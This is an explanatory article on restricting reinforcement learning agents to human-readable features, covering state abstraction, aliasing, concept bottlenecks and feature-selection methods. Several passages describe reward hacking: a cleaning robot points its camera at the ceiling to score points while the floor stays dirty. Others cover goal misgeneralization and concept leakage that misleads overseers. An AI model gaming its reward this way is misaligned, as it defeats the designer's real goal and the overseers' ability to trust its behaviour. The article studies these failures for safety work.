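# Confining AI agents to human-legible state features: what it prevents and what it costs

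## What it means to confine an agent to legible features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many rounds shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. These agents often take in raw data, such as the pixels of a camera image, and use a neural network to turn the data into actions in a way that people find very hard to understand.

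Some researchers propose limiting the agent's input to a short list of quantities that a person has chosen and named and can read, such as the position of a ball, the distance to the door, or the charge left in a battery. These quantities are called legible features. Supporters expect an agent confined to them to find fewer ways of cheating and to make its mistakes where people can spot them. Critics answer that the list will leave things out, and that the agent will be unable to take those things into account.

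### The agent's problem

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such step, and a discount factor. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, earns 7 units and moves to state 15. When it later takes action 2 in state 65 again, it earns 5 units and moves to state 44. The result of an action is partly random, so the agent has to learn what tends to happen.

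The agent's rule for picking an action is its policy, $\pi$. A policy can be as simple as a table ("in state 65, take action 2"), or it can give probabilities over actions. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points that arrive in three steps are worth 7.29 points now. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest reading $\gamma$ as an interest rate, or as the probability of living another step. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average,

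$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

and training is a search for a policy with a high value.

A standard MDP assumes that the agent perceives the state exactly. Confining the agent to legible features deliberately drops that assumption. A function maps each detailed state to a few features, and the policy receives only their values, so the agent can't distinguish states that share the same values. Grouping states this way is called state abstraction. If two states in the same group require different actions, the result is aliasing.

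### Where the restriction can sit

A designer can require legible features in what the policy sees, what the reward depends on, or the actions. Restricting one of these does not restrict the others.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) writes the policy as $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$, where $g$ turns the state $s$ into named concepts and $f$ picks an action from those concepts alone. Sometimes $g$ is ordinary code that reads an object's coordinates from a simulator. If the agent has only images, $g$ has to be a trained network that predicts the concepts. Researchers call the layer that holds those predictions a concept bottleneck, and it is meant to be the only route from input to decision.

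The designer can also compute the reward from named quantities, typically as a weighted sum, such as points for each clean square of floor minus points for each unit of battery spent. This choice is separate from the choice of policy input, so a policy that reads three features may still train on scores from a human judge who watches the whole room, and a policy that reads raw pixels may train on a reward with two terms. The agent cannot respond to something missing from the policy's input, and it has no reason to respond to something missing from the reward.

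A designer can also restrict the agent's actions. In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) had an agent play the video game Pitfall with seven commands, including WalkRight, JumpLeft and Up. Each command triggered a fixed sequence of joystick signals. WalkLeft, for instance, took four frames of the game, one to start the movement and three idle ones to let the animation finish. The agent could act only through these sequences. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) combine all three restrictions in their Atari-playing SCoBots, described in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

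### A cleaning robot and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the risk of accidents with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A simpler version of this robot is enough for most of the arguments about legible features.

The robot works in a single room, which its designer has divided into squares. Its policy uses three features: its position, its battery level, and whether dirt is visible to its camera. It can drive to a neighbouring square, vacuum, recharge, swivel the camera or wait. It earns one point for every step on which no dirt is visible.

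The room also holds a vase, which the designer left out of both the features and the reward. People move it to a different square each day. This matters because if the vase never moved, a penalty for breaking it could teach the robot which square to avoid, since the robot knows its own position.

The designer wants a clean room with everything in it intact, and a reward that expressed this would be the true reward. The robot instead trains on the one-point rule, which is the proxy reward.

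### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Terms for the ways agents fail are often used loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. This looseness makes it harder to judge a restriction on features, because a restriction that prevents one failure may have no effect on another, or may cause it.

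Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. The cleaning robot can do it by pointing its camera at the ceiling. It then sees no dirt and earns points at every step, while the floor stays filthy. In Amodei and colleagues' version, the robot closes its eyes. There may be nothing wrong with the robot's information or its learning, because the fault is in the rule that awards points.

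Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make the idea exact. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that the proxy ranks $\pi'$ higher and the true reward ranks $\pi$ higher:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the two rooms at 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no outcome scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.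 Whether an omission from the reward is harmful therefore depends on the combined value of what the designer left out relative to what the designer kept.

Relying on a shortcut is a different problem, which can arise even when the reward is sound. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail to carry over to harder conditions. Such a rule relies on a cue that goes with the right action in training but later stops doing so. If the cleaning robot is trained only in rooms where dirt collects by the door, it may learn to head for the door. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a running and jumping video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere,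 the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this result.

A highly skilled agent can learn a shortcut even when its reward is exactly right. Langosco and colleagues think this may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

An agent confined to legible features can't respond to differences that those features leave out. Suppose the cleaning robot stands on the same square on two mornings, with the same charge and the same dirt reading. On one morning the vase is on the square ahead, and on the other that square is clear and lies on the way to the dirt. The robot will treat both mornings alike, whatever its reward and however long it trains.

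A theorem in *Global Coherence* (2026) states that a fixed rule from readings to actions can be right in every situation if and only if, for each possible reading, all the situations that produce it share at least one acceptable action. If the robot must drive forward on the clear morning and must not on the other, no fixed rule works. If waiting is acceptable on both mornings, the rule can have the robot wait on both, but a robot that always waits will get little cleaning done.

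A robot can break a vase for several reasons. It may have no feature that represents the vase, or it may detect the vase well but have a reward that favors speed and ignores breakage. Amodei and colleagues classify the second case under "negative side effects" and reserve "reward hacking" for clever solutions that satisfy the letter of the objective but pervert its spirit. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking more broadly, so that it covers both categories, provided that breaking the vase earns the robot extra reward. Adding a vase feature would help only if the robot lacked one.

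### What supporters claim and what critics charge

Supporters claim that a confined agent has fewer reward hacks available to it. Amodei and colleagues suggested an early version of this idea, "adversarial blinding", which uses training techniques to keep an agent from understanding some part of its environment, such as how its reward is produced. A short feature list is a cruder way to do this, since it leaves the information out of the agent's input. Supporters also apply the argument to shortcuts. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, removed a feature so that an agent playing Pong could no longer watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

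They also claim that people can oversee such an agent more easily. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator who sees a robot do something odd and has to decide whether it has made a mistake or is acting correctly for a reason that is not obvious. If the robot drives straight at a box while its obstacle feature reads "none", the operator knows that the feature is wrong. The operator can then overwrite the reading and let the policy act on the corrected value, which researchers call an intervention.

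Critics charge that the method builds in misspecification, because the agent cannot learn its way past anything the designer forgot or got wrong, as with the vase. Zabounidis and colleagues themselves say that assuming the concepts alone are enough to choose the action is strict in practice. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to scores that lump different behaviours together. Restricting the agent to a feature list is supposed to protect such rewards, but the list has a similar flaw, since it lumps different situations together.

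The other objection is that named features can create false confidence, because a feature's name may not describe what its value contains. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input the predicted concepts depended on and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A related problem is leakage, in which a concept's predicted value carries information beyond its label and the decision layer uses that information. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage makes the concepts harder to interpret and corrections to them less effective. An overseer may then be worse off than with an opaque agent, because they may wrongly believe they understand what the agent is doing.

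### Where the idea came from

The method began as a way to make agents learn faster, not as a safety measure. Diuk and colleagues introduced object-oriented MDPs, which describe a state as a list of objects with attributes and relations. In their Taxi problem, a taxi on a grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, and the agent can apply what it learns at one wall to all the others because they behave the same way. On a ten-by-ten grid, their agent needed 821 steps to learn an optimal policy for a set of test positions, compared with 19,866 for a comparable algorithm without objects. The concern with human oversight came from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict clinical signs such as bone spurs from a knee x-ray and then to grade arthritis from those signs, so that a radiologist could correct a sign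 and see how the grade changed. This revived a design used in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, before networks trained to go straight from pixels to answers became more accurate. From 2022 on, researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues made each agent in a group act on human-understandable concepts and reported performance equal to that of standard policies. Zabounidis and colleagues did much the same for teams of robots playing tag, with the stated aim of letting an expert intervene.

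In all of this work, a person supplied the list of features. *CDE* (2025) describes this as a weakness of the concept-based methods, since the right concepts may vary between environments. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes algorithms that select the concepts automatically.

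## Choosing which features the agent may use

A confined agent has to treat all the states in a group alike, so choosing its features means deciding which differences between states it can ignore. Researchers developed state abstraction theory to shrink problems too large to solve directly. The theory offers tests for making this choice and some estimates of how much a bad choice reduces the agent's performance.

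### What the states in a group must share

The tests depend on the value of an action. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the discounted reward an agent collects on average if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The best action in $s$ is the one with the highest $Q^*$. Many agents learn by estimating these values from experience, and the classic method is Q-learning.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what states must have in common to be grouped together. The strictest kind, bisimulation, preserves the model of the environment by grouping two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of rooms that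 count as equivalent when their dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs. The loosest kind requires only that the same action be best in both states.

Walsh, Li and Littman summarised what each kind guarantees in their follow-up paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. "Planning" in the table means computing a policy from a known model of the grouped problem.

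| What the states in a group share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups, for every action | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The optimal value $Q^*$ of every action | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Estimates may never settle, but the actions they favour are optimal |
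| The best action only | Policy can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

The criterion in the bottom row can make the agent choose badly, even though it matches the question a designer would naturally ask about a feature, which is whether the agent would ever need to act differently because of it. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Vacuuming the filthy room on the left earns 10 points and vacuuming the nearly clean room on the right earns 1, but turning right earns an extra half point on the way. Vacuuming is the best action in both rooms, so the designer drops the feature that tells them apart. The robot now has the same value estimate for both rooms, so it turns right for the extra half point. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it collects $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$ points, when turning left would have earned 9.

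Turning left at the fork and vacuuming in any room would have been a perfect policy. The theorem from *Global Coherence* about shared acceptable actions guarantees that such a policy exists, but not that an agent that learns by estimating values will find it. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search through policies directly may still succeed.

One example is a grid world with four features: the agent's two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and carries a larger penalty the higher the colour already is. Another raises the counter for a fixed penalty. A test based on $Q^*$ drops the counter but keeps the coordinates and the colour, because the colour changes the value of one action, even though that action is never optimal. Requiring only the best action and its value to match allows the colour to be dropped too. Requiring only the best action to match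 leaves a single coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone produces a suboptimal policy.

Preserving $Q^*$ is safe for both planning and learning and usually merges more states than preserving the model does, but finding $Q^*$ requires solving the problem first. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related environments and keeping every feature that matters in at least one of them. They warn that the list may be incomplete if the sample is small or the agent ends up somewhere unusual.

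### When grouped states are only similar

In a realistic problem hardly any two states have exactly equal action values, so an exact test would merge almost nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed it. States may share a group if, for every action, their optimal values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting optimally from state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the best policy for the grouped problem, then

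$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, merging states introduces an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each action's value, and because each value is used to compute the values of earlier states, the error can build up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Second, the action that looks best can be worse than the best action by twice that amount, since the agent may overrate the one it chooses and underrate the other. Third, the agent can repeat the mistake at every time step, which multiplies the loss by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

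If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns the full reward at every step collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so no policy can be worth more than 10. The bound on the loss is then $200\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2, a fifth of the maximum value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 20, which is uninformative because the agent can't lose more than 10.

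In general, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $(1-\gamma)/2$. That threshold is 0.05 here, on a scale that runs to 10, and 0.005 for an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, on a scale that runs to 100. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs features that distinguish states more finely for the bound to be informative. States can also be grouped by similar rewards and transition probabilities, which doesn't require computing $Q^*$, but the guarantee is much weaker because its bound also grows with the number of states. For 100 states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it allows a loss of about 1,800.

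Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tried the method on five small problems with $\gamma = 0.95$, where the maximum value is 20. In one, a grid of ten rows and four columns where only moving up earns reward, grouping the states in each row cut 40 states to 10 with no loss of value. In a version of the Taxi problem, the policy lost nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.025, where the bound already allows a total loss. Beyond that, performance collapsed. Abel and colleagues attributed this to the task having a goal, because the agent earns no reward once grouping states hides information it needs to reach that goal. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined smoothly. A designer who removes features one at a time and watches the score may therefore see no warning before the agent stops working.

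### Aliasing

A feature can be accurate, easy to read and obviously relevant, and still leave out the one thing the agent needs to know. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) describes an agent on a line of five squares with the goal in the middle. The agent starts on one of the other four squares and can move left or right, and each move succeeds half the time. An agent that knows which square it is on heads for the goal and needs an average of two attempts to move one square.

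Now suppose the agent's only feature is its distance to the goal. The squares on either side of the goal look identical but require opposite moves, which is aliasing. Any rule that always makes the same move at the same distance will fail from at least half of the starting squares, however long it runs. An agent that tosses a coin at every step reaches the goal in 10 steps on average, while one that remembers what it has tried needs about 4.74.

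The designer can fix this without giving the agent more information. The distance has two possible values, 1 and 2. The side of the goal the agent is on also has two possible values, and if the designer uses that instead, the agent does as well as if it saw everything. Konsta and colleagues found something similar on a three-by-three grid with the goal in one corner. The agent reached the goal in 2.25 steps on average with two sensors in the right places, the same as with full sight, but took 2.75 when the two sensors were elsewhere.

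Choosing what the agent should observe is hard in general. Konsta and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a given number of distinguishable observations is enough to reach a target score. If the agent has no memory and never acts at random, an algorithm can decide this, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

In the worst case the damage from aliasing has no limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved this with just two states that look the same to the agent. Action A is right in one of them and action B in the other. The right action earns $R$ points and takes the agent to the other state, while the wrong one costs $R$ points and leaves it where it is. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible results are:

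- An agent that can tell the states apart earns 10.
- An agent that always takes the same action earns one point at best and then loses one at every later step, for a total of −8.
- An agent that picks at random earns 0 on average, which is the best a fixed policy without memory can do.
- An agent that alternates between A and B earns at least 8, but it has to remember whose turn it is.

All of these gaps grow in proportion to $R$, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues concluded that the best policy without memory may have to act at random, and that even this policy can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that sees the full state. Acting at random is an awkward remedy here because the agent is meant to behave in ways people can follow.

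The example also helps explain the square in Abel and colleagues' bound. If the rewards are 1 and 0 instead of $R$ and $-R$, each action's value differs by only 1 between the two states. Yet an agent that always takes the same action collects at most 1 point out of a possible 10, because it repeats the same mistake.

Singh and colleagues also found that when states are aliased, there may be no single policy that is best for every observation, because a change that improves the agent's prospects after one observation can worsen them after another. The designer then has to decide which observations matter more.

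Even when the permitted features allow a good policy, training may not find it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) separates the loss due to the restriction from the loss due to training, in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly. The agent observes and pushes one quantity, while a second quantity that it cannot observe keeps disturbing the first. The best policy without memory has a loss only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. But a standard learner, in which a value estimator guides changes to the policy, has its equilibrium at a policy whose loss is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. The value estimator cannot represent the hidden disturbance, so it overestimates how much the visible quantity matters, and the resulting policy reacts about fifteen times too strongly.

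This resting point describes the learner's average behaviour, and Gözel does not prove that actual training runs reach it. Six runs that started at the best policy all drifted away from it, and after 1.2 million steps they were reacting about three times too strongly. In Gözel's experiments with deep networks, it helped to change how far the learner looks ahead before it relies on its own value estimates, but giving the agent memory didn't help.

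*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that the usual guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning do not directly apply when an agent learns its model from grouped observations, because the samples it collects depend on one another.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) tests for aliasing by comparing two estimates of a policy's value that rely to different degrees on the estimated value of the next observation. If the features capture everything that matters, the two estimates agree, so a gap between them is evidence that the features omit something. The lack of a gap is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because in one constructed example the hidden differences cancel exactly and the gap is zero for every policy.

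### Decision-Relevant Selection

Designers mostly choose features by hand, train an agent, look at its score and try again. Raman, Milani and Fang automate the choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, using the theory of state abstraction. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), starts from a bank of yes-or-no features, such as whether a ball's horizontal velocity is below −1, and picks at most $k$ of them.

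DRS needs the action values $Q$ of a reference agent that has no restriction on what it sees. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference in value that any action has between them:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|.$$

The abstraction error of a feature set is the largest Q-distance between two states that have the same value for every feature in the set. If the reference agent is optimal, this error is the $\varepsilon$ in Abel and colleagues' bound.

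In one example, four states numbered 1 to 4 form a ring, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns a point for every step it begins in state 1 or 3. The designer can give it one of two features, "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3".

With the first feature, the agent stays put on odd numbers and moves off even ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this policy is worth 10 from states 1 and 3, and 9 from states 2 and 4, where it misses the first point. The average is 9.5, the highest any policy can reach. With the second feature, states 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent's best rule is to stay in state 3 and otherwise keep moving in one direction, say right. State 3 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 9, but state 1 is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ and state 4 only $0.9 \times 9.1 = 8.19$. The average is 9.07, which matches the 9.1 that Raman and colleagues report. It is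 lower than with the first feature because the agent leaves state 1, where it should stay.

The abstraction error is 0 for the first feature. It is 1.9 for the second, because staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2. So the error ranks the two features correctly, but it predicts the size of the loss very poorly. The bound allows a loss of 380, while the actual loss is never more than 0.9.

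To choose among many features, DRS solves an optimisation problem. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the set includes feature $c_j$, and let $Y_{s,s'}$ be 1 if the set separates states $s$ and $s'$. The core of the problem is

$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}(1 - Y_{s,s'}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_j \le k, \quad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j \mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')].$$

The chosen set of features separates two states only if at least one of those features differs between them. Each pair the set does not separate incurs a penalty equal to its Q-distance. A further constraint requires the set to separate a minimum share of the pairs whose best actions differ, for which Raman and colleagues use 75%. Another takes the pairs in order of Q-distance, starting with the largest.

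Raman and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest possible abstraction error for its size, but the proof relies on the ordering constraint and sets the minimum share to zero. They dropped the ordering constraint in their experiments because it was too strict and hurt performance, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested. If the action-value estimates are off by up to $\delta$, the abstraction error can also rise by $4\delta$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a $\delta$ of 0.01 adds 8 points to a loss bound that is useful only below 10.

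The selection problem is NP-hard, but an agent visits few of the possible combinations of features. Pong has 228 candidate features, which allow up to $2^{228}$ combinations. Only 1,951 of these appeared in 200,000 steps of play. The selection took less than ten minutes in every environment, not counting training the reference agent.

All of this assumes that the features are read correctly. When a network has to predict them from images, Raman and colleagues show that no selection method can guarantee anything if the errors fall in the worst places. If an adversary takes the two states with the largest Q-distance and flips, in one of them, every feature that tells them apart, the agent will confuse the two states it most needs to distinguish. Each predictor is then wrong in only one state, so high accuracy does not rule this out. A variant called DRS-log makes the milder assumption that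 errors are random and independent. A feature with 95% accuracy then keeps two states apart about 90% of the time, and one with 85% accuracy about 75% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption because one blurred image can cause errors in several features at once.

### How well the selected features worked

The experiments covered CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; MiniGrid, where it fetches a key to open a door; the Atari games Pong and Boxing; and a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. DRS could pick a quarter of the candidate features. Raman and colleagues compared it with picking features at random, picking those that vary most, and a greedy method that picks features one by one according to how well they account for the action values.

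With perfectly accurate features, DRS beat the best of these alternatives by 159% in CartPole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did badly in Pong. DRS and DRS-log were the best or close to it when features were predicted from images, a condition tested everywhere except in insulin dosing. In MiniGrid, DRS consistently chose features for the direction the agent was facing, which the greedy and highest-variance methods left out.

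In MiniGrid, having more features raised the score an agent could eventually reach, and more accurate features let it get there with less training. Agents needed both enough features and enough accuracy. In CartPole, on a scale from 0 to 100, agents with two features never got beyond 38, and agents with 85% accuracy never got beyond 43, but three features with 95% accuracy reached 77. In Pong and insulin dosing, even 95% accuracy was too low for near-optimal performance. A quarter of Pong's candidate features is also 57 yes-or-no features, which is a lot for a person to take in at a glance.

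In a test on bird photographs, DRS picked the same 112 attributes, out of 312, that researchers had picked by hand and usually use to classify these images. The method that simply takes the attributes that vary most also picked those 112, so the result is weak evidence for DRS in particular.

To simulate interventions, Raman and colleagues also deliberately undertrained most of the agents and feature predictors, then corrected a random half of the features while the agent was running. After the corrections, agents with DRS features outscored the best alternative by 87% in MiniGrid, 40% in CartPole, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. They were already ahead before the corrections, so these figures do not measure how much the corrections helped. The effect is clearer in CartPole, where correcting half of the features raised the DRS agent's score by 7% and correcting three quarters raised it by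 30%. DRS-log sometimes did worse under intervention, because it had chosen its features to suit error rates that the corrections then changed. The simulated corrections were always right, but corrections made by people may not be.

### Features that the reward ignores

DRS measures relevance by action values, which depend on the reward the designer wrote down. If people care about something that the reward ignores, the algorithm therefore has no basis for selecting a feature to represent it. This is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Raman and colleagues report.

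On one of the cleaning robot's two mornings, the vase is on the square ahead, and on the other it isn't. The robot earns a point for every step on which it sees no dirt. If the vase doesn't hide any dirt and driving through it doesn't slow the robot down, every action is worth exactly the same on both mornings. The Q-distance is then zero, and any feature with the slightest effect on the score would be chosen over a vase feature. If the reward also took off five points for a broken vase, driving forward would be worth about five points less on the morning with the vase, and the vase would be among the most relevant things in the room.

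The stricter kinds of abstraction don't help. Even a bisimulation can merge the two mornings, because their rewards are the same and the vase, like the wallpaper in the dishes example, doesn't affect anything that earns reward. The value-loss bound doesn't protect the vase either. It limits only the loss of specified reward, so a robot with an abstraction error of zero can still break a vase every day.

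The problem is worse if the reference agent has learned to cheat by pointing its camera at the ceiling. It can do this from any square, so the value of its actions depends heavily on the camera angle and hardly at all on its position. DRS would then tend to keep the camera angle and might well drop the position, which a robot needs in order to clean.

Testing the finished agent won't expose the omission if the test uses the same reward, because the score will be the same with or without the vase feature. Someone has to notice the vase independently. The designer can then force the feature into the set by fixing its $x_j$ at 1, which uses one of the $k$ places. The robot will still have no incentive to use the feature until the reward changes too.

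## Building and training an agent behind a bottleneck

Once the designer has a list of features, they build the two parts of the policy $\pi(s) = f(g(s))$. The function $g$ computes the features' values, and $f$ picks an action from them. If a simulator reports the features, the designer only has to train $f$. If the agent has only a camera, the designer has to train $g$ too, and someone has to supply correct feature values for that training.

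### Training the two parts together or separately

Zabounidis and colleagues trained both parts of their robots' policies at once. Training a network means reducing a number called the loss, and they added two losses together:

$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C L^{C}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is all the adjustable numbers in $f$ and $g$. The first term falls as the agent earns more reward, and the second falls as the predicted concepts get closer to their labels. For a numerical concept, such as the angle of a pole, the second term is typically the squared error. For a concept with categories, such as whether a door is open, it penalises $g$ for giving the right category a low probability. The weight $\lambda_C$ sets how much accurate concepts count relative to reward. If it is small, training can distort a concept when doing so earns more reward, which is one way leakage can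 arise.

Joint training also needs a label for every state the agent visits. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, it required between 1 million and 15 million labelled states per task.

The alternative is to train $g$ first on a limited set of labelled states, freeze it, and then train $f$. Freezing $g$ stops the reward from changing what the concepts mean. But suitable states to label are hard to find, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. If the task is to fetch a key and open a door, the agent will seldom get through the door. A concept predictor trained only on the agent's attempts will see few examples of states beyond the door, and it may fail just when the agent learns to reach them.

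### From objects to a decision tree

SCoBots, the Atari-playing agents of Delfosse and colleagues, are built from separate parts. The first, an object extractor, turns each frame into a list of objects with their category, current and previous position, size, colour and, in some games, orientation. In the main experiments, OCAtari did this by reading the game's memory, so the lists were almost perfect.

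A fixed set of functions, with no learned parameters, then computes relations such as the distance between two objects along each axis, an object's speed, or the point where one object will cross another's path. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a small neural network with two layers of 64 units to choose actions from these numbers.

A person can now understand the network's inputs but not the network itself, so an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. VIPER runs the tree in the game, looks up the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, and refits the tree to those actions, giving most weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In the game Skiing, a person can follow the tree to the action "right" and see that the tree selected it because the horizontal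 distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

An expert can also prune the agent's inputs and actions before training. Delfosse and colleagues removed raw colour values from the inputs in all nine games they tested. They removed most of the relations in most games, and in Pong they removed the opponent from the inputs. Pruning also saves computing time, because the number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of objects. In Kangaroo, training took over 21 hours without pruning and 6 hours with it, compared with almost 11 hours for an agent that learned from pixels.

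Pruning relations hurts performance more for some forms of $f$ than for others. Each test in a decision tree compares one number with a threshold. Whether the ball is above the paddle depends on the difference between two positions, and a tree that has only the positions must approximate this difference with many separate tests. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. The neural networks did significantly worse in only one, since a network can compute the difference from the positions. A designer who wants a readable decision rule therefore has to put more work into the features.

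### The cost of labels

LICORICE, the method of Ye and colleagues, applies when the agent has only images and labels are expensive. It alternates between the two kinds of training for a few rounds:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random sample of the states it visits, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.
2. Several concept predictors, usually five, guess the concepts in the sampled states, and an annotator labels the states on which they disagree most. If three of the five put the key in column 2 and two put it in column 3, the disagreement is 2/5.
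3. $g$ trains on all the labels so far and is then frozen.
4. $f$ trains on the output of $g$, and the improved policy starts the next round.

Ye and colleagues tested this on image versions of CartPole, two MiniGrid tasks and two Atari games. The scores below are percentages of what an agent scores when given the true concept values.

| Task | Labelled states, joint training | Labelled states, LICORICE | Score, accurate labels | Score, GPT-4o labels |
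|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

Joint training scored between 97% and 100%, so using fewer labels barely reduced performance. The most important part of the method varied by task. With a single round of labelling, the CartPole score fell to 53%. Without the random sampling of states, DoorKey fell to 78%. Without the disagreement rule, DynamicObstacles averaged 58%, though runs varied enormously.

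Labelling takes more work than the label counts suggest, because each state needs a value for every concept. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so 300 states require 3,600 values. Pong has seven, so 5,000 states require 35,000. The accurate labels came from the games' own code or memory, as a stand-in for a perfect human annotator. One of Pong's concepts is the paddle's "jerk", the rate at which its acceleration changes, which a human would have to work out from four consecutive frames.

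A good score also doesn't show that $g$ predicts the concepts correctly. With 1,000 labelled states, the Pong agent reached 99% of the maximum score while 65% of its concept predictions were wrong. With 5,000, the error was still 24%. These figures exaggerate how inaccurate the predictions were, because most of the concepts have well over a hundred possible values and even a slightly wrong value counts as an error. But $f$ learns from the predictions of $g$, not from the true values, so it can also adapt to consistent mistakes. A designer who stops collecting labels once the score levels off may end up with features whose values don't match their names.

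The last column of the table shows the results when labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that accepts images, replaced the accurate ones. GPT-4o got 13% of the concept values wrong in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey and more than 80% in the two Atari games. In CartPole it read the cart's position and the pole's angle well but did poorly on velocities, which require comparing frames. More labels did not reliably help. The DynamicObstacles agent scored 93% with 200 labels and 88% with 300.

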